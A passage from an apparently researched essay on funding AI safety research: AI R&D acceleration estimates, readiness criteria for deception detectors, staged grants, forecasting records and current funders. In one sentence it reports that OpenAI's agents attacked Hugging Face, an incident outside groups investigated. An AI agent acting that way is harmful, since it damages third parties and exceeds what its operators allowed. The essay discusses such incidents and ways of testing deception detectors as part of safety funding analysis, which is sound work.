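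METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives a more direct estimate. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they found that the scores of Anthropic's models on a broad capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When they included other companies' models, the estimate fell to 1.4. They guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the current acceleration.

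Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check METR's conclusion. Still, METR is an outside group that took no payment from Anthropic and was willing to criticise it. In a review that May, METR (2026) had judged that a survey of Anthropic's staff provided little evidence about the level of risk. Some informed observers had expected much less acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

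Both figures concern the development of more capable models, and safety research may not keep the same pace. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of METR's evidence involves tasks with clear answers. Retraining a probe or running an attack on a defence is such a task, but deciding whether a text describes a model's real motives is not.

Progress does not speed up as much as staff do, because experiments also need computing power. Researchers disagree widely about how much faster staff would have to work to double overall progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses about five times, and puts the figure implied by the AI Futures Project's model at around eight. Anthropic's own estimate implied about forty. Safety research might gain more from fast AI workers than these figures suggest, since,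 according to Anthropic, it usually needs less computing power than training a leading model.

AI seems especially likely to shorten the wait for re-tests. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in 2024 AI systems could reproduce the results of published research about 20 percent of the time on one benchmark, and that fifteen months later they had nearly solved it. A sceptical funder can now have someone repeat an experiment for a fraction of what it used to cost. But repeating an experiment confirms only that the result is real, and somebody still has to choose a fair baseline.

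Whether a technique with a deadline is ready in time depends on how fast safety research moves compared with AI in general. Suppose that, at the old pace, a technique needs three more years of research and the models that require it are four years away. If capabilities now advance twice as fast, those models will arrive in two years, and the research must run 1.5 times as fast to be ready. At 1.3 times, it would finish almost four months late. If capabilities advance only 1.4 times as fast, the research needs a speed-up of 5 percent. So the same evidence that makes a shorter wait for the technique plausible also suggests that the deadline will come sooner.

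A funder should therefore stop using delays from medicine or spacecraft to estimate how long work that is mostly coding and well-defined experiments will take, and could reasonably expect such work to take half to three-quarters as long as it used to. Faster work doesn't justify raising the chance of success by the same proportion, because AI can also help a team reach a dead end sooner and help more teams announce breakthroughs. The funder should change the 10 to 30 percent range only when a new group of announced techniques has a better record.

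### Deciding in advance what "ready" means

Entry criteria are the practice with the best evidence. Costs grew far less in weapons programmes that met a strict readiness standard at the start than in the rest, though this may be partly because those programmes were easier.

In his essay on hype, Funk suggests asking where a technology is already in use and what its users report, how its advantages and cost compare with the old method, and whether it is still improving. For a safety technique, a funder could turn these questions into a written standard before seeing any results. For example, a detector of deception might count as ready only if:

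- a team with no tie to the inventors has run it on at least two families of current models;
- it finds more planted cases than a linear probe or a model that reads the transcript, at the same rate of false alarms;
- it still works after skilled attackers have had a fixed number of days to defeat it;
- the cost of running it is below a stated share of the cost of running the model.

Some evidence from medicine supports choosing the test in advance. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin found in 2015 that 17 of 30 large heart-disease trials funded by a US government institute before 2000 reported a clear benefit. After researchers had to register their main outcome in advance, 2 of 25 trials did. Other changes may have contributed, but researchers who have named an outcome beforehand can't search the data for a more favorable one.

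### Paying in stages and buying re-tests

A funder can combine milestone payments with independent re-tests. Suppose a £1 million grant supports a technique that has a 20 percent chance of maturing and would be worth £4 million if it did. Paying the full grant at the start loses £200,000 on average, because the technique's expected value is only £800,000 (0.2 × £4 million).

Suppose the funder instead pays £200,000 for early work and an outside comparison with the baseline, then pays the other £800,000 only if the technique beats the baseline. With the same chances as before, 30 percent of techniques do, so the average cost is £200,000 + 0.3 × £800,000, or £440,000. The funder gets a mature technique 14 percent of the time, which gives an expected value of £560,000. The funder can therefore expect to gain £120,000 on average, rather than lose £200,000.

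With staged funding, the funder abandons three in ten of the techniques that would have matured, because they lose the comparison. Staging also works badly when an early test is a poor guide or when a team can't hire people without a longer commitment. Teams may aim for the easiest milestone, though a comparison on cases that an outsider chooses is harder to game than a promised number of papers.

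There is little direct evidence that milestone payments or funds for re-tests lead to better safety research. In the clearest example of a re-test changing a decision, Google DeepMind gave basic SAE research a lower priority after its own team compared SAEs with probes. That team had the authority to act on the result. An outside re-test has less effect unless someone has agreed beforehand what will happen if the technique loses.

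### Writing down forecasts before a grant

A funder that records a probability for each grant can later check whether its discounts were too heavy or too light. Funk's 2017 paper cites research in which people who receive regular feedback, such as weather forecasters and bridge players, were well calibrated, meaning that their 70 percent forecasts came true about 70 percent of the time. Grants take years to resolve, so a funder also needs forecasts about intermediate events, such as whether an outside team will repeat the main result within twelve months.

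Few organisations keep such records. Hanson describes firms that didn't want internal forecasting markets even though they accepted that the markets were cheap and more accurate. Hanson's explanation is that a manager who needs a coalition behind a project has reason to avoid a written record of respected colleagues' doubts. Hanson argues that public bets would help because the two sides must define their disagreement clearly enough to settle the bet. A grant-maker can get much of that benefit by asking staff who oppose a grant to record their own probability beside the recommendation.

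Coefficient Giving, one of the largest funders of AI safety research, has for years had staff attach probabilities to the expected results of grants. In 2022, under its former name, Open Philanthropy, it reported that the several hundred forecasts it had scored were fairly well calibrated. This shows that grant-makers can forecast the results of their own grants with reasonable accuracy, but calibration scores don't measure whether they choose better grants as a result.

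### What large funders are doing now

In 2026 Coefficient Giving is recruiting founders as well as funding existing teams. Its *Project Tailwind* invites people to start ambitious organisations for "critical, unsolved problems that no one owns". This fits the argument about neglected work, since a grant makes more difference where there is no other funding. New organisations have no track record, so entry criteria and early milestones are more useful.

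Coefficient Giving also pays for outside scrutiny. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that Redwood Research is funded by a $36 million grant from the foundation and was one of two groups that OpenAI brought in to investigate its agents' attack on Hugging Face. Investigating an incident is different from re-testing a new technique, but both require skilled people whose salaries don't depend on the developer.

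The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project takes a more conventional approach. It opened in July 2025 with £15 million and offers grants of up to £1 million and access to computing power. Grants of that size let a funder spread its money across many methods, and it can use a second round to check progress since the first. Anthropic is among the project's backers, so grants to re-test Anthropic's own techniques would need an independent judge.

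The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body that funds high-risk research, has concentrated its funding more. It set aside £59 million for Safeguarded AI, a programme to develop AI whose safety people can check with mathematical proofs. For one part of the programme, ARIA planned to pay several teams for a few months of design work before choosing one for an £18 million grant. This is a form of staged payment, but judging a design is a weaker test than comparing a working technique with a baseline.

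Much of the future funding depends on the companies whose techniques it would be used to examine. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI go public. Chen (2026) notes in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* that Anthropic has since done so, and asks how likely the leading AI companies are to lose about 80 percent of their value within two years. One person who replied cited Claude's estimate of 10 percent and thought the true figure might be higher.

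Such a crash would hit staged grants hardest, because their later payments are only promised. It would also leave re-tests unfunded just as developers were cutting their own safety budgets. A funder that wants independent re-tests in 2028 should set the money aside now, in assets whose value doesn't depend on how AI companies do.
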